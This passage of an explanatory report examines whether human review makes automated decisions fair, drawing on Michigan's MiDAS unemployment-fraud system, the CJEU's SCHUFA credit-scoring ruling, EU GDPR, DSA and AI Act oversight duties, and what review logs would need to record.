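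The agency's counts of automated cases also differ. The final review put 64% of the cases in the computer-only group. In the federal lawsuit that led to the review, the agency had estimated that about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication", the parties' term for decisions by the program. The two counts probably used different definitions of human involvement, which makes any comparison between the groups less certain.

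### Why the human step let errors through

The best evidence on the investigators comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The table lists the agency's reasons, and its last column adds an interpretation.

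| Reason for reversal | Share | What the original investigator would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% | Weekly wages, and permission to reject the averaging |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | A conversation with the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | More time, or a duty to reopen the case |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Probably a closer look at the file |
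| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Closer attention to the file might have prevented the errors in the fourth row, but they made up only a twentieth of the total. In nearly three-quarters of the reversals, the agency had followed a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator could have spent an hour on such a case, applied the practice correctly and still reached an unsupported finding.

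Automation bias may have contributed to these results, but it isn't needed to explain them. The district court found that staff could make fraud decisions using the same "logic trees", or sets of if-then rules, that MiDAS used. A person who applies the same rules to the same data will repeat most of the program's mistakes.

Michelle Davison's case shows that a named reviewer can add little. An agency employee opened a fraud investigation in October 2014 after her former employer claimed that she had quit her job. MiDAS sent the questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later notice to that address was returned in November. She gave the agency a new address in December, but nobody resent the questionnaire. In January the agency found that she had committed intentional fraud. An examiner later swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved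 the decision. If so, two people agreed to the finding even though Davison may never have received the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in 2017.

Staff decisions could also go wrong without MiDAS. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped automated fraud decisions, administrative judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of the cases they heard. Those cases included disputes unrelated to fraud, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the figure isn't comparable with the other two. Still, it is a reason not to assume that staff rarely make mistakes.

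### Who answered for the mistakes

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which the agency promised to keep several reforms. Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, employers' wage records would have to let the agency match wages to particular weeks, and the agency would not collect while an appeal was pending. The last two matter as much as the first, because they gave reviewers better evidence and kept claimants from losing money to a mistake before it was corrected.

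Grant Bauserman had lacked that protection. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he objected in time. The agency took his tax refund the following June anyway, then decided in September that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people in his position could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution. For that ruling, the court assumed the claimants' allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether the violation had occurred.

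Three months later, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, so many people whose money the state took during MiDAS's first 17 months received nothing from the settlement. The agency's own review, however, had led to $20.8 million in refunds.

Holding individuals responsible was harder. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects" (Associated Press, 2017). The *Cahoo* claimants sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors. The district court saw strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people basic fairness but refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected. One reason was that the amount of human input varied from case to case, though this occasional input had done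 little to protect claimants.

By 2023, Moffett-Massey and one other supervisor were the only staff defendants left in the case. The federal appeals court granted both immunity because no earlier ruling had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The remaining claimants had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The judges nevertheless wrote that it "does not make sense" to let a program make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent. They added that they would have ruled the same way if staff had directed every step of the process.

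MiDAS itself outlasted most of these disputes. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still designing its replacement.

### When a credit score is the decision

In Michigan, the agency both ran the program and made the decision. When different organisations have these roles, each may say the other is responsible. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

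Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article, as set out in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret the article.

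On December 7, 2023, the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The ruling rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from the lender's independent choice, as the National Law Review explains. The Court relied on a finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

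The German court that referred the case had worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the lender couldn't because SCHUFA had never disclosed it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people don't invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national law allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

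### An agent that staff nearly always follow

Suppose an EU benefits office runs an agent in notify-only mode, so it can flag suspected fraud but cannot stop a payment. An officer reviews each flag, and officers uphold 980 of 1,000. The agent's flag may still count as an automated decision, even though an officer signs each decision.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned two separate organisations. The benefits office both runs the agent and employs the officers, so it can be required to explain what both do. But the Court looked at how strongly the score affected the outcome, and that reasoning also applies to a single office. If a flag leads to a penalty in almost every case, the office can't safely rely on the officer's signature to stay outside Article 22.

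The 98% rate doesn't prove that the officers are rubber-stamping, either, because nearly all the flags may be correct. The office needs to know how the officers treat wrong flags, and whether they base their view on the evidence or on the flag. An officer who obtains weekly wage records, speaks to the claimant and then agrees with the agent has relied on it much less than one who reads its summary and clicks to approve.

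If the flag does count as a decision, the office needs one of the three exceptions. The most likely is a law that authorises the system, and the GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud monitoring as a possible use. That text also calls for safeguards, including a right to human intervention, an explanation and a way to challenge the result. An officer who routinely follows the agent would be a poor choice to provide that intervention, because they would not have formed their own view of the case.

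MiDAS would have been hard to defend under such a rule. The computer-only cases were automated, and the staff who applied its logic trees drew strongly on its output, in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

### The other EU duties and their dates

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the AI Act add duties of their own.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
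| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints, which can't be solely automated | Since February 2024 for platforms generally |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
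| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with the necessary competence, training and authority must oversee high-risk systems and be able to override them | The same dates |

The rule on complaints allows a platform to run an agent in enforcing mode and let it remove a post at once, as long as qualified staff supervise the decision if the author complains. Small platforms are generally exempt, so the gardening forum probably wouldn't have to comply. FastComments cites Article 17 of the same law as its reason for holding bans until a person approves them. That article requires platforms to explain their restrictions and disclose automated decisions, but it doesn't itself require prior human approval.

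An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties. The 2027 date applies to uses the law lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits and creditworthiness. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the 2027 date, the GDPR remains the main protection for someone whom an automated benefits agent wrongly flags.

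Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to disregard the system's output. That would help an officer who distrusts a flag, but not one whose manual contains the same mistake as the agent. Article 12, which covers logging, sets minimum log contents, including who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. A benefits office could therefore keep a compliant log of its agent's activity and still be unable to show what its officers did.

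The Act might not cover a system like MiDAS, because its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is a fair description of a logic tree. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion.

### Does a reviewer make a faulty system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He cites evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly, because they defer to wrong advice and often can't tell when to override it. Rules that rely on them therefore give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty system by promising that someone will check it, and when the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval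 before they start.

The Michigan case supports much of this. The state reversed almost half of the more than 22,000 fraud findings that investigators had reviewed. In court, the state's witnesses attributed several plaintiffs' findings to individual examiners, even where the program had carried out part of the process. But those examiners did not end up bearing the blame. The claimants sued officials and contractors, the state paid, and the courts released the officials. The larger danger in this case was that responsibility was spread too widely for anyone to bear it.

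One reply is that Michigan's remedy was also human review. Staff reversed about 44,000 findings once they had a different rule on averaged wages, more information and instructions to look for mistakes. People in the same agency could evidently correct the program's errors under those conditions. This is consistent with Green's argument, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and doesn't claim that it never can.

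A second reply is that removing the reviewer could make matters worse. A person can call a claimant, notice a returned letter or accept an explanation that isn't one of eight printed answers. MiDAS could do none of these. Even an unreliable reviewer may prevent some wrongful penalties, which helps the people who would have received them, whether or not the system should exist. This is a good reason to keep reviewers in a system already in use, but it gives little support for adopting a new system.

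Requiring proof in advance is also difficult in practice, because an agency can't measure how its staff will respond to an agent until they have used it. A trial on closed cases could supply part of the evidence without exposing anyone to a penalty. Michigan could have given investigators 500 old files with known outcomes, including some with averaged wages, and counted how many wrong flags they rejected. The result might have revealed the faulty rule before October 2013.

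Green's criticism is therefore most persuasive against laws that require only that a person be present. The appeals court in *Bridges*, a facial recognition case, similarly saw that an officer's check of a match couldn't make up for the lack of rules on who went on the watchlist. The case against oversight is much weaker where an agency has to show how often its reviewers reject wrong flags and who must act when they stop rejecting them.

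### Entries that would show a person decided

MiDAS logged each stage of a case, such as "pending adjudication" or "issue closed", along with an employee's username, or the word "batch" if the program had changed the status automatically. The log was inadequate, even though it recorded more than many systems do.

Hyon Pak's case shows why. On December 29, 2014, an employee entered Pak's answers to some old questionnaires and opened several fraud cases. The log shows that about four hours later, "batch" moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". One employee testified that she saw no evidence of automation, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself. The log contradicts them on who closed the cases, but it doesn't rule out that somebody looked at the file first. In Davison's case, usernames appeared beside every stage but one, but the agency still accused her without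 an answer from her.

A username shows who changed a status. To show that this person made a decision, the intended-action record would need entries about what happened before the change.

| Entry | What it would have revealed in Michigan |
|---|---|
| Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | Whether Davison's examiner had seen the returned letter |
| Separate findings on overpayment and intent | That silence was often the only basis for finding intent |
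| Attempts to reach the claimant, and whether they succeeded | Whether the claimant had received the question |
| The reviewer's own view before seeing the agent's verdict | How often the verdict changed that view |
| A reason that refers to a fact in the case | Whether thousands of findings shared one stock sentence |
| Flags the reviewer rejected, and what happened next | Whether investigators could say no, and how many people they cleared |

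The last row would have clarified the 44% figure. The state could have compared the cases investigators received with those they upheld, and seen whether the investigators had stopped most of the program's mistakes or almost none.

No single log entry proves that the officer made the decision, because a reviewer can open a document without reading it, and one who must give a reason will soon have a few ready to paste. The entries are more convincing together and across many cases. If an officer opens the wage records in every case, writes reasons that differ with the facts and rejects most of the incorrect flags a supervisor has planted, the officer is almost certainly making the decisions. If the reasons are identical and the planted errors pass, the agent is making them, even if the log names the officer.

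Agencies also have to keep these records until any dispute is over. Davison won her appeal 28 months after the agency's finding, and MiDAS reopened claims that were up to six years old. A benefits office that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence long before most of Michigan's claimants got a second hearing.
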